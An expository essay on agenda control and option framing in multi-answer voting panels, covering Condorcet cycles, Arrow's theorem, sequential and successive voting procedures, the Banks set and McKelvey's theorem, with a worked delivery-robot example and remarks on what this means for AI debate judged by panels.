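# Agenda control and option framing when a panel of judges chooses among several answers

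## Why a third answer changes the problem

Agenda control is the power to affect a group's decision by choosing which options it votes on and in what order. Option framing is the power to choose how those options are divided up and described. Either power can sometimes change the decision without giving any member a new reason to think differently. Most of the theory comes from the study of committees and legislatures, but it applies to any group that has to choose one of several answers. We call such a group a panel, its members judges, and the possible answers candidate answers. The judges may be people or AI systems.

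One possible use of such panels is in AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic form. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks a winner. The verdict serves as the training signal, so a system that repeatedly debates a copy of itself learns to argue in ways that win. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the best way to win. Whether that claim holds for real judges and real questions has to be tested by experiment. The basic form has one judge and at most two answers. If a panel judges three answers instead, the verdict can depend on the voting procedure as well as on the arguments.

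### Two answers

Suppose a city asks nine judges whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements or to ban them. If everyone votes, one answer gets more votes than the other, and most people would say the city should go with that one. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave this intuition a proof. He started from conditions that a fair rule for choosing between two answers might have to meet:

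- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- All judges count equally, so that swapping two judges' ballots makes no difference.
- Both answers count equally, so that if every judge switched sides the result would switch too.
- The rule responds to votes. A judge who moves towards an answer never hurts it, and if the vote was tied, that one move breaks the tie.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all of these conditions. A rule that gives some judges' votes more weight breaks the equality of judges. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for any change favours the status quo, and so breaks the equality of answers. Favouring one answer may be deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that a criminal jury works with a presumption in favour of one of its two verdicts.

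Agenda control is limited when a panel has only two answers to choose from. There is only one comparison to make, so nobody can gain by choosing the order. The agenda setter could still influence which two answers reach the panel or how they are described.

### Three answers and nine judges

The city now adds a middle option, so it can allow the robots freely (A), license a limited number of operators (B), or ban the robots (C). The nine judges rank the three answers as follows.

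| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (allow) | B (license) | C (ban) |
| 3 | B (license) | C (ban) | A (allow) |
| 2 | C (ban) | A (allow) | B (license) |

When the judges compare the answers two at a time, A beats B by 6–3 and B beats C by 7–2. Yet C beats A by 5–4, because only the four judges in the top row rank A above C.

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a pairwise majority vote. This panel has none because its majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each answer loses to one of the others. This pattern is called a majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785, and it is now known as Condorcet's paradox because the majority preferences are inconsistent even though each judge's ranking is consistent.

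The cycle looks less strange once one sees that each majority is a different group of judges. Those in the first and third rows of the table prefer A to B, those in the first and second prefer B to C, and those in the second and third prefer C to A. No judge belongs to all three majorities. In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Miller (2015) objects to the singular phrase "cyclical majority" because no single majority has cyclical preferences.

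The cycle also undermines one argument for AI debate, which assumes that a best answer exists. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with two debaters recommending a holiday destination to a judge who can rank any two destinations. The first debater has to open with the best destination, because the opponent would answer anything worse with something better and win. If the judge is this panel, deciding by majority, the second debater can beat every opening by answering A with C, B with A, and C with B.

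"Pick the answer that most judges support" is a clear instruction when there are two answers, but it has several readings when there are three, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows with a similar example. On this panel, no answer is the first choice of a majority. A has the most first choices, with four, so it wins under plurality rule, where each judge names one answer and the answer named most often wins. Goodin and List defend plurality rule, but only for ballots that collect a single vote from each person. Such a ballot would not show that five of the nine judges here prefer a ban to A.

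### Agendas, and two ways of voting on them

Committees often choose among several options by voting on them in pairs. The panel compares two answers, then compares the winner with the next answer, and so on. The winner of the last vote is the decision. The agenda is the list of answers put to a vote and the order in which the panel compares them. The agenda setter is whoever decides all or part of the agenda.

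Suppose the chair puts A against B first and then the winner against C, and the judges vote sincerely, each choosing the answer he or she prefers in each pair. A beats B by 6–3, then C beats A by 5–4, and the city bans the robots. The panel never votes on B against C, which B would have won by 7–2, so no one could tell from the record of the meeting that the majorities form a cycle.

The four judges in the top row end up with a ban, their last choice. They could have avoided this by sophisticated voting, in which a judge works backwards from the final vote to see where each earlier result will lead. If A survives the first vote, it will lose to C in the second. If B survives, it will beat C. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and seven judges prefer B. So the four judges who like A best vote against it in the first vote, B wins 7–2, and the city ends up with licences.

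The agenda and the rankings are the same in both cases, yet the results differ. But sophisticated voting requires the judges to know the whole agenda in advance, and to know enough about one another's preferences to predict the later votes. Miller remarks that this calculation becomes less plausible as the number of options grows.

### What Arrow proved

One response to the cycle is to blame pairwise voting and look for a better procedure. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 how good such a procedure could be. He considered every method of turning individual rankings into one collective ranking, and he set five conditions, given here in the modern form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

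- The method works for any rankings the judges may turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every judge prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- There is no judge whose strict preferences the collective ranking must always follow.
- The collective ranking of two answers depends only on how the judges rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

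Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two answers. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second, as it did with the nine judges.

Most other familiar methods fail the last one. Under the Borda count, for example, each judge gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. On this panel A and B score ten points each and C scores seven. Suppose the four judges in the top row change their minds about licences and move B from second place to last. They still prefer A to C, so no judge's ranking of A against C has changed. But C now scores eleven, A ten and B six. C has overtaken A because four judges lowered B. A debater arguing for C might therefore do better to attack B than to attack A, and voters may benefit from misreporting where they rank an answer that has no chance of winning.

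Arrow's theorem has narrow implications for a panel with a decision to make. Its conditions concern how a method behaves across all possible sets of rankings, so it does not imply that any given panel will have a cycle. How often real panels do is an empirical question. The theorem also does not apply to methods that use more than rankings, such as grades on a common scale, and it leaves open which condition one should give up and what would be lost by doing so. The political scientist William Riker drew a broader conclusion from it, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

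The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise among an odd number of judges if the answers can be arranged on a line so that each judge has a favourite point and likes answers less the further they are from it. Allowing, licensing and banning seem to form such a line, from permissive to strict, but the two judges in the bottom row do not fit it because they rank the middle answer last. If they had ranked the answers C, B, A, then B would have beaten A by 5–4 and C by 7–2, making B the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner wins pairwise voting in any order because it beats every other answer.

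In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defended his second condition, that the collective ranking be consistent, by arguing that it makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. A panel with a cycle lacks that protection, so an agenda setter may be able to influence its choice.

### What a setter might control

The order of comparison is the most studied means of control. When the chair put A against B first, judges who voted sincerely ended up with a ban. If the chair had put B against C first, B would have won that vote and then lost to A, and the robots would have gone ahead unrestricted.

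A setter who controls the list of answers can have just as much power, even without a sequence of votes. If the setter drops licences (B) as unworkable, the panel chooses between free use (A) and a ban (C), and bans the robots by 5–4. If the setter drops the ban instead, A beats B by 6–3, and if the setter drops free use, B beats C by 7–2. The setter can therefore get any of the three results from this panel by removing one answer. The setter could also add answers, for instance by splitting licences into a strict and a lenient version.

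A setter can also influence the result through wording, by calling C "a ban on delivery robots" or "keeping pavements for pedestrians", or by presenting B as a light form of permission or as a near-ban with exceptions. Wording changes the result only if it changes how some judge ranks the answers, and finding out whether it does requires evidence about how judges respond. Changes to the order or the list can alter the result while every judge's ranking stays fixed, so anyone who knows the rankings and how the judges will vote can work out the effect by counting. The effects of list and description are not fully separate, because the presence of one answer can change how a judge sees the others.

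### When a cycle means that someone is wrong

When a question has two possible answers, and which one is true does not depend on what the panel thinks, there is a second argument for majority rule, also due to Condorcet. If each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the judges err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows. With nine judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. The assumptions about accuracy and independence can both fail. If judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right less often than a single judge. Nine copies of one AI model are likely to share their mistakes, so together they may be little more reliable than one judge.

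Suppose the city had asked which of the three policies would lead to the fewest injuries. The facts put the policies in some order, possibly with ties. If majorities place A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, at least one of those majorities must be wrong. Better evidence might remove this cycle, and one can in principle test a voting procedure by how often its result is correct.

The question the city did ask is at least partly about values. The four judges in the top row may care most about cheap delivery. The three in the second row may put safety first and trust inspectors to ensure it. The two in the bottom row may want clear pavements but think that, if robots must come, licences would only hand the trade to a few large firms. Each ranking is reasonable given what that group cares about, and all nine judges could agree on every fact. So the cycle need not mean that anyone has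 made a mistake, and more evidence need not remove it. The central claim behind AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, does not help if all the debaters are honest and the order of voting determines which of them wins.

When there are only two answers, majority rule can be justified on such questions too because it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. With this panel, the same reasoning gives no stable answer. If the city chooses A, five judges would rather have C. If it chooses B, six would rather have A, and if it chooses C, seven would rather have B. One could argue for A because the majority against it is the smallest, but that relies on a further principle that the five judges who would prefer a ban have no obvious reason to accept.

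## How the order of pairwise votes picks the winner

The nine-judge panel has a majority cycle, in which A (allow the robots) beats B (license them), B beats C (ban them), and C beats A. If the panel decides by a sequential pairwise vote, the chair can choose from three agendas, because the order within the opening pair doesn't matter. The table shows which answer wins under each agenda when the judges vote sincerely.

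| First vote | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins 6–3 | A against C: C wins 5–4 | C (ban) |
| A against C: C wins 5–4 | C against B: B wins 7–2 | B (license) |
| B against C: B wins 7–2 | B against A: A wins 6–3 | A (allow) |

When three answers form a cycle, each loses to exactly one of the others. The answer that enters last always wins, because the first vote removes the only answer that would have beaten it. A chair who wants a ban therefore holds it back until the panel has voted between A and B.

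A member may need no special authority to hold an answer back. Miller quotes Duncan Black's 1948 account of "ordinary committee procedure", in which one member moves a proposal, another moves an amendment, the committee votes between the two, and someone may then move another amendment against the winner. Any member who waits before proposing something sets part of the agenda. Other bodies fix the order by rule. *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) describes how Robert's Rules, a manual of meeting procedure, puts the latest amendment to the vote first and the status quo last. If a ban were already the law, that rule alone would lead this panel to a ban, even though nobody had chosen the order for that purpose.

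### An answer that every judge thinks worse

Suppose someone proposes a fourth answer, D, which allows the robots but charges a fee that nobody on the panel wants. Every judge ranks D just below A.

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | D | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A | D |
| 2 | C | A | D | B |

All nine judges prefer A to D. A and D each beat B by 6–3 and lose to C by 5–4. The chair puts A against C, then the winner against B, then the winner of that vote against D. C beats A by 5–4, B beats C by 7–2, and D beats B by 6–3, so the city adopts the fee. A would have beaten D unanimously, but it lost the first vote, and the procedure never brings back a defeated answer.

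The chair has to know the judges' rankings to do this. Four answers give twelve distinct agendas. C wins under five of them, A and B under three each, and D under one, so an order drawn at random would seldom produce the fee.

### Which answers can win under some agenda

When judges vote sincerely and there are no ties, an answer can win under some agenda exactly when it is in the top cycle, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (Miller, 1977) proves this. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that answer. On the panel with the fee, it contains all four answers, because A beats D, D beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

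An answer outside the top cycle cannot win, because every answer has to come up for a vote at some point and a member of the top cycle can lose only to another member.

It is harder to show that every member of the top cycle can win. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for constructing the order. The setter can always arrange the members in a ring in which each answer beats the next, here A, D, B, C and back to A. The setter then starts with the answer just before the desired winner and reads the ring backwards. For D, that gives A, C, B, D, the order that produced the fee. Each new answer beats the winner of the previous vote. A would beat D, but it loses to C in the first vote and never faces D.

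Fewer answers can win when judges are sophisticated, meaning that they look ahead. Banks worked out which ones, using a shortcut for finding the winner that he credits to Shepsle and Weingast. The shortcut starts by keeping the answer that enters last, then moves back through the agenda one answer at a time, keeping each answer only if it beats every answer kept so far. The last one kept is the winner. If A faces B first and C enters last, we keep C, keep B because it beats C, and drop A because it loses to C. B wins, as it did when we worked backwards through the votes earlier.

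The kept answers form what Banks calls a chain, meaning they can be listed so that each beats all those below it. A chain is maximal if adding any other answer would create a cycle. Banks proved that an answer can win under some agenda exactly when it is at the top of a maximal chain. Economists now call the set of these top answers the Banks set.

One direction of the proof gives the setter a way to make the top answer of a maximal chain win. The setter puts the chain at the end of the agenda, ordered from top answer to bottom, and everything else in front. Each answer in front loses to something in the chain, since otherwise it could have joined at the top, so forward-looking judges will disregard it. The other direction starts with a winning answer and the chain kept along with it. No outside answer can beat every member of that chain, because the shortcut would then have kept it. Any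 answers that can still join must therefore go below the winner, which stays on top when the chain is extended until it is maximal.

On the panel with the fee, the maximal chains are A–D–B, C–A–D and B–C, so the setter can still make any of the three original answers, A, B or C, win. Sophisticated judges never choose D, the fee, under this procedure, because the longest chain with D at the top is D–B, and A can be added above D. According to Banks, at least three answers can win whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so a setter without one never has fewer than three to choose from. Miller had shown in 1980 that an answer cannot win if another answer beats both it and everything it beats. Banks found an example with nine answers in which one passes Miller's test but still cannot win under any agenda.

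The setter also has to order the answers differently when judges look ahead. With three answers in a cycle, sophisticated judges choose B when C enters last, A when B enters last, and C when A enters last, so the last answer to enter always loses. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) shows that under sophisticated voting, any answer that can win under some order can also win when it is placed first. A setter who saves a favourite for late in the agenda, expecting sincere votes, may therefore see it lose if the judges are sophisticated.

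Judges don't have to be quite so calculating to pick a winner from the Banks set. Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Structure of the Banks set*, report that three other voting processes lead to the same set, including a model of a small committee whose members vote sincerely but avoid cycles.

### Voting on one answer at a time

The US Congress and the British, Finnish and Swedish parliaments use the sequential pairwise vote, also called the amendment procedure. Many other European parliaments, including those of Germany, Denmark and Spain, use the successive procedure, in which the chamber accepts or rejects the answers one at a time. The first answer it accepts wins, and if it rejects all but the last, the last one wins.

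What counts as a sincere vote is less obvious here, as Barberà and Gerber remark. Bredereck and colleagues assume that a judge accepts an answer only if he or she prefers it to every answer still to come. On the original panel, no answer is the first choice of five judges, so whichever comes first fails and the panel decides between the other two. Putting an answer first therefore has the same effect as striking it from the list, and the setter can again get any of the three results.

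Under the successive procedure, the setter may have power even when there is no cycle. Suppose the two judges in the bottom row of the original panel rank the answers C, B, A, which makes B the Condorcet winner. If B is voted on first, it is rejected because only three judges prefer it to both of the others. C then beats A by 5–4, and the city bans the robots although seven of the nine judges would rather have licences. A Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda.

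More generally, any answer that can win under some agenda of the amendment procedure can also win under some agenda of the successive procedure. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, traces this comparison to Black and Miller. It also holds for sophisticated judges, with whom any answer in the top cycle can win under the successive procedure, but only those in the Banks set, a subset of the top cycle, can win under the amendment procedure. Barberà and Gerber extend the comparison from simple majorities to every other voting quota.

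They explain the difference by what the first answer on the agenda has to do to win. Under the successive procedure, it has to beat only the answer the panel would end up with after rejecting it. Under the amendment procedure, it has to keep winning as each further answer comes up.

If the chair takes the answers in the order D (the fee), B, C, A, judges who look ahead know that rejecting D leads to B, because C would beat A at the end and B beats C. The vote on D is in effect a choice between D and B, which D wins by 6–3. Nine far-sighted judges therefore adopt the fee, even though all nine prefer A. Barberà and Gerber use a three-voter example with the same pattern of majorities to prove that the successive procedure can give a setter strictly more choice.

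### Finding a winning order

Bredereck and colleagues show that even a large agenda is open to control if the setter knows how every judge ranks the answers. Twenty answers have more than two quintillion possible orders, but the setter doesn't need to try them all. For the amendment procedure, a computer can count the pairwise votes, find the top cycle and arrange it in a ring. With n judges and m answers, the work grows in proportion to nm² + m³. For nine judges and twenty answers, that is about 12,000 elementary steps, which takes a computer no noticeable time.

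For the successive procedure the setter builds the agenda from the back:

1. Put the favourite last.
2. Look for an answer that a majority does not prefer to everything already placed, and put it in front.
3. Repeat until every answer has a place. If at some stage all the remaining answers would win such a majority, no order will do.

In the example where B was the Condorcet winner, a setter who wants C, the ban, to win puts it last. A can come before C because only four judges prefer A to C, and B can come first because only three judges rank it above both A and C. The work of finding such an order grows with nm².

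If the setter knows only parts of the rankings, deciding whether an answer could win is NP-hard under either procedure, which means that no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of answers grows. This difficulty gives a panel with only four answers little protection against agenda control.

The voters' rankings may be a better protection against agenda control. Bredereck and colleagues took 135 sets of complete rankings, each from an odd number of voters, from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data. They counted how many answers, besides the one that would win anyway, could win under some voting order if people voted sincerely. In the 108 sets with three or four answers, no other answer could win under the amendment procedure, so every group had a Condorcet winner. In the sets with five or more answers, an average of 3.5 per cent of the other answers could win. The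 successive procedure was more vulnerable, with averages of 15.7 per cent in the smaller sets and 8.1 per cent in the larger ones.

In the journal version of the study, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) conclude that both procedures are "safe" against such attacks in the real world. That seems a little strong, because the setter in these tests could only reorder a list that other people had drawn up. A setter who can also propose new answers may find one that beats the Condorcet winner and creates a cycle to exploit.

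### Knockout brackets

A panel could also hold a knockout tournament, in which it votes on pairs of answers and then pairs the winners until one remains. In a balanced bracket of four answers, each must win two pairwise votes to be chosen, whereas the last answer in a sequential vote needs to win only one.

With the fee on the list, there are three possible brackets. C wins if the first round pairs A with B and C with D, or A with C and B with D. A wins if it pairs A with D and B with C. B and D cannot win, because each beats only one other answer and a winner must beat two. So if the judges vote sincerely, a chair can make any of the four answers win in a sequential vote, but only A or C in a bracket.

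This protection weakens when there are more answers. Suppose the chair adds four fillers, which every judge ranks below A, B, C and D, and puts three of them in one half of the bracket with D. In the other half, C beats A, B beats the fourth filler, and B then beats C. D reaches the final by beating only fillers, then beats B 6–3.

### Order in juries and courts

The examples so far hold each judge's ranking fixed, but the order in which real judges consider the answers may also affect what they think of them. Jurors in murder trials often have several verdicts to choose from, and they usually consider the harshest first. In *Considering the Harshest Verdict First*, Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien (1986) ran two experiments with a mock murder trial. They told some participants to consider the verdicts from harshest to most lenient, and others to start with the lenient ones. In both experiments,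 those who started with the harshest gave significantly harsher verdicts. Greenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people treat the first verdict as a hypothesis, look for evidence that confirms it, and stop searching too soon.

This effect doesn't depend on a cycle or on disagreement among judges, so it could sway even a single judge. It also works in the opposite direction from the vote counting in the successive procedure. On the nine-judge panel with sincere voting, the first answer lost, whereas these mock jurors leaned towards the verdict they considered first. A setter who controls the order of verdicts would have to guess which effect is stronger in a given case, since the two experiments measured only one of them.

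The order of the evidence also matters, and here too there is some sign that coming early helps. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of witnesses and testimony. Simulated jurors returned the most guilty verdicts when the strongest evidence of guilt came first. Earlier research pointed the other way, so this result is tentative.

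Appeal courts decide cases one after another, with no chair to set an agenda, and under the doctrine of stare decisis they are supposed to stand by their earlier decisions. Easterbrook (1982), in *Ways of Criticizing the Court*, argued that this makes legal doctrine path dependent, meaning that the final rule depends on the order of the decisions even when no judge's view changes. Easterbrook imagined nine US Supreme Court justices who disagree about the constitutional clause against an establishment of religion.

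| Number of justices | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Forbid all aid to religion | Require only neutrality | Balance several factors |
| 3 | Balance several factors | Forbid all aid to religion | Require only neutrality |
| 3 | Require only neutrality | Balance several factors | Forbid all aid to religion |

As with the delivery robots, the rule that comes up last wins. If the lawyers in the first case argue only about forbidding aid and neutrality, forbidding aid wins 6–3. A later case introduces balancing, which beats forbidding aid 6–3, and precedent prevents the judges from returning to neutrality. If the first case had been about balancing and neutrality, neutrality would have won, then lost to forbidding aid in a later case.

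Another of Easterbrook's examples involves two linked questions: whether a constitutional right of privacy protects abortion, and whether it protects private sexual conduct between adults. Three justices say yes to both, three say no to both, and three would protect only abortion. Six of the nine therefore think the two questions must have the same answer. If abortion comes up first, the right wins by 6–3 and the court extends it to sexual conduct. If sexual conduct comes up first, the right loses by 6–3 and the states may prohibit abortion too. *The Condorcet set*, a mathematical study of majority voting on connected questions, shows that in general the order can matter exactly when separate majority votes on all the questions would contradict one another, as they would here.

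Something similar happened in Apodaca v. Oregon (1972). Eight justices held that state and federal juries must follow the same rule, and five held that federal juries must be unanimous. The Court still decided that state juries need not be, because Justice Powell, one of the five, thought the two rules could differ. Easterbrook imagines the Court settling the state question first, then whether the two rules must match, and then the federal question. The first two rulings would then have been precedent for not requiring federal juries to be unanimous either.

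Courts are probably less path dependent than the hypothetical examples suggest, because precedent is looser than the examples require. The Court recognised a right to abortion in 1973 and three years later let stand a state law against private sexual conduct, so it did not take the path in the privacy example. Easterbrook cites these decisions and would accept the point. The article recommends that a court relax stare decisis when there are three or more tenable positions, and Easterbrook thinks the Supreme Court already does so. This leads to inconsistent decisions, for which critics then blame the justices.

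The cycle is also an assumption. If the three justices who favour neutrality had ranked forbidding aid second, that option would have beaten both rivals in any order. Where the order does matter, perhaps nobody chose it. Litigants choose what to argue and the Court selects most of its cases, but Easterbrook attributes the resulting sequence to luck, so this is an example of path dependence more than of agenda control.

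Pairwise votes on a short list of answers can lead only to members of the top cycle. Easterbrook's bolder claim, that some sequence of majority votes will lead to any rule, is therefore too strong for such a list. He cites the political scientist Richard McKelvey, whose theorem is about answers that can vary continuously, such as the size of a fee.

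## McKelvey's theorem: from any answer to any other

Suppose the city has decided to license delivery robots and must now set an annual fee and a speed limit. Each can take any value, so the panel no longer has a short list of answers. A setter can always propose something between two answers or further out than either. Political scientists describe such choices with the spatial model, in which each answer is a point and each dimension is a criterion on which answers differ. Each judge has an ideal point, the answer that judge likes best, and prefers whichever of two answers is nearer to it.

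We can write each answer as a pair of numbers. The first is the change in the fee, in hundreds of pounds, and the second is the change in the speed limit, in km/h. The answer (2, 1) raises the fee by £200 and the limit by 1 km/h, and negative numbers are cuts. To keep the geometry simple, assume that every judge cares as much about £100 as about 1 km/h. The panel has three judges. Ruth wants to leave both terms alone, so her ideal point is (0, 0). Omar wants a higher fee and the same speed limit, so his is (4, 0). Jun wants a somewhat higher fee and much faster robots, so Jun's ideal point is (2, 3).

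The criteria needn't be physical quantities. For example, a panel comparing written answers might place them by how detailed and how cautious they are.

### One criterion

If the panel had only the fee to decide, the three ideal points would be 0, 2 and 4, and Jun's 2 would beat any other fee. Ruth and Jun would vote against any higher fee, and Jun and Omar against any lower one. This is Duncan Black's median result. The same condition that rules out cycles on a line also makes the median judge's favourite the Condorcet winner, because that judge and everyone on one side are a majority against any move to the other side.

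Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, adds that when judges go strictly by distance, the majority agrees with the median judge about every pair of answers. The other judges' exact positions make no difference. Omar could demand an extra £4,000 instead of £400, and 2 would still win.

### Two criteria

With two criteria, an answer that takes the median on each can still lose a majority vote. The median fee is 2 and the median speed limit is 0, which gives (2, 0), but (0.6, 0.9) beats it. Ruth's distance from the answer falls from 2 to 1.08 and Jun's from 3 to 2.52, so both vote for the change, and only Omar objects.

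On a line, all the majorities that want to leave an answer want to move in the same direction, but on a plane Ruth and Jun can agree on one direction while Omar and Jun agree on another. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion fails when candidates differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which no challenger can beat the average voter's favourite if winning requires 64 per cent of the votes.

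In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when simple majority rule has a stable answer. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) restate the result in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. It applies to a finite number of judges whose preferences vary smoothly, at most one of whom has the answer being tested as an ideal point. No nearby answer beats that answer if and only if the other judges can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. If judges prefer answers closer to their ideal points, the ideal points of each pair must lie on a straight line through the answer, one on either side. With an odd number of judges, the unpaired judge must have the answer as an ideal point. Any move then displeases that judge and at least one member of every pair, so it cannot win a majority.

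Five judges with ideal points at (0, 0), (−3, 0), (3, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2) satisfy Plott's condition, and no answer beats (0, 0). If the last judge moves from (0, 2) to (0.1, 2), the slightly different answer (0.05, −0.001) beats (0, 0) by 3–2, and no unbeaten answer exists anywhere. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, makes the same point by slightly shifting one ideal point in a drawing of five. If ideal points can fall anywhere, the chance that they satisfy Plott's condition is practically zero. Three judges with different ideal points satisfy it only if one point lies exactly on the line between the other two. The ideal points of Ruth, Omar and Jun form a triangle, so every answer loses to some other answer.

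The theorem has an exception if judges share an ideal point. McKelvey and colleagues give an example of five voters in which two have the same favourite and the other three surround it asymmetrically. No alternative beats that favourite, because a challenger would need the votes of all three others, and no move away from the favourite pleases them all. This could matter for a panel of AI judges that are copies of one model.

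An even number of judges also makes it a little easier for an answer to remain unbeaten, because a challenger then needs at least two more votes than its opponent. For example, suppose one judge's ideal point is at the center of a regular pentagon formed by the ideal points of five others. A small move from the center in any direction pleases at most three of the six judges, which gives a tie at best, and this stays true if the ideal points shift slightly. Saari proves that with two criteria, such robust examples exist under simple majority rule for even panels but not for odd ones. With three criteria, they do not exist for even panels either.

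### The theorem

The absence of a stable answer might not matter much if majorities only moved the panel around a small central area. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that cycles would generally stay within such an area. His article prompted Richard McKelvey to look into the question, according to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey proved a result that, for an odd number of judges, can be stated as follows.

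Suppose that answers are points in a space of two or more dimensions, that each judge prefers whichever of two answers is nearer to the judge's ideal point, and that every answer loses to some other answer by majority vote. Then for any two answers x and y, there is a finite list of answers that starts with x and ends with y, in which each answer after the first beats the one before it by majority vote.

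Since x and y can be any two answers, there is also a path back from y to x, so any two answers belong to a common majority cycle. With a short list, a setter could only reach answers in the top cycle. Here the top cycle is the whole space, so it rules out no answer. An online introduction, *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, quotes McKelvey's conclusion that one could design a voting procedure to lead from any point to any other, including points that are worse for everyone.

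### Why there is always a path

The proof uses median lines, which are lines with at most half of the ideal points strictly on each side. The line through Ruth's and Omar's ideal points is a median line because only Jun's ideal point is on one side and none are on the other. The argument below, for two dimensions, follows Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*.

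1. Take an answer x that is not on some median line, and find its mirror image on the other side of that line. Let y be any point on the straight path between x and its mirror image. The judges who prefer y are those on y's side of the line halfway between x and y. That halfway line is parallel to the median line and nearer to x, so every judge on or beyond the median line prefers y. With an odd number of judges, they are a majority. An answer therefore loses to every point between itself and its mirror image.

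2. It follows that an answer is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, which is Plott's condition in another form. If the median lines have no common point, consider the smallest circle that touches all of them, called the yolk. At least three median lines just graze this circle, because otherwise a smaller one would do.

3. Wherever x is, at least one of those three lines has x and the centre of the circle on the same side. The centre is then nearer to x than to x's mirror image in that line. So by moving almost all the way to the mirror image, the setter gets a new answer that beats x and is further from the centre.

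4. The setter can repeat this as often as necessary. The gains do not dwindle away, so the answer can end up as far out as the setter likes. Once it is far enough out, every judge is nearer to y than to the current answer, whichever y the setter had in mind. The setter proposes y and it wins.

The setter may therefore lead the panel to a very bad answer before proposing a moderate one. The panel will then accept the moderate answer because it prefers it to the current one.

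### Three judges led to a worse answer

Suppose the starting terms are (2, 1), in the middle of the triangle formed by Ruth, Omar and Jun. The table gives each judge's distance from four successive answers.

| Answer | Ruth (0, 0) | Omar (4, 0) | Jun (2, 3) | Vote against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | (starting terms) |
| (2, −0.9) | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.90 | Wins 2–1, with Ruth and Omar |
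| (−1.53, 1.45) | 2.11 | 5.72 | 3.86 | Wins 2–1, with Ruth and Jun |
| (4.66, 5.58) | 7.27 | 5.62 | 3.71 | Wins 2–1, with Omar and Jun |

Each proposal lies just short of the current answer's mirror image in the line through the two judges whose votes the setter wants. The mirror image of (2, 1) in the line through Ruth and Omar is (2, −1), so the setter proposes (2, −0.9). The next two mirror images are about (−1.6, 1.5) and (4.79, 5.66).

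After three votes, the city's fee is £466 above the present one, more than even Omar wanted, and its speed limit is 5.58 km/h higher, faster than even Jun wanted. All three judges are much further from this answer than from the one they started with. If anyone could propose (2, 1) again, it would win 3–0.

A setter is unlikely to want (4.66, 5.58) itself, and more plausibly shares one judge's view. At the start, each judge's ideal point would have lost to (2, 1) by 2–1, but all three beat (4.66, 5.58) unanimously. Once the panel has reached that point, the setter can choose which judge gets his or her way. A setter who agrees with Omar doesn't need the full sequence, because Omar's ideal point, (4, 0), already beats (2, −0.9) with the votes of Omar and Jun.

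### Later versions, and a correction

Straight-line distance is a demanding assumption, since a judge may care more about speed than about money or dislike a high fee more than a low one. McKelvey (1979) dropped it in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, requiring only that each judge's preferences vary continuously and that no two judges' preferences coincide in any region. Virtually all points then belong to the same cycle, unless the preferences meet extremely restrictive conditions at the cycle's edge. The result extends beyond simple majority rule to any rule under which, however the judges divide into two camps, exactly one camp can decide. Giving some judges more votes than others would therefore not solve the problem by itself, as long as no judge can decide alone.

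*Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (Schofield 1978) also allows more general preferences, provided that they vary smoothly, but it requires the answer to change continuously, with a majority supporting each small change. Miller warns that people often confuse this result with McKelvey's theorem, which depends on jumps. In the example, Ruth and Omar would support a gradual cut in the speed limit from (2, 1) to (2, 0) but would stop there, because any further cut moves the answer away from both of them. The proposal (2, −0.9) wins only because the judges compare it directly with (2, 1).

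With two criteria, a continuous path can therefore hardly leave the triangle between the three judges, where no change would please all of them. Feld and colleagues, citing later work by Schofield, expect the restriction to small steps to be much less of an obstacle when there are more than two criteria.

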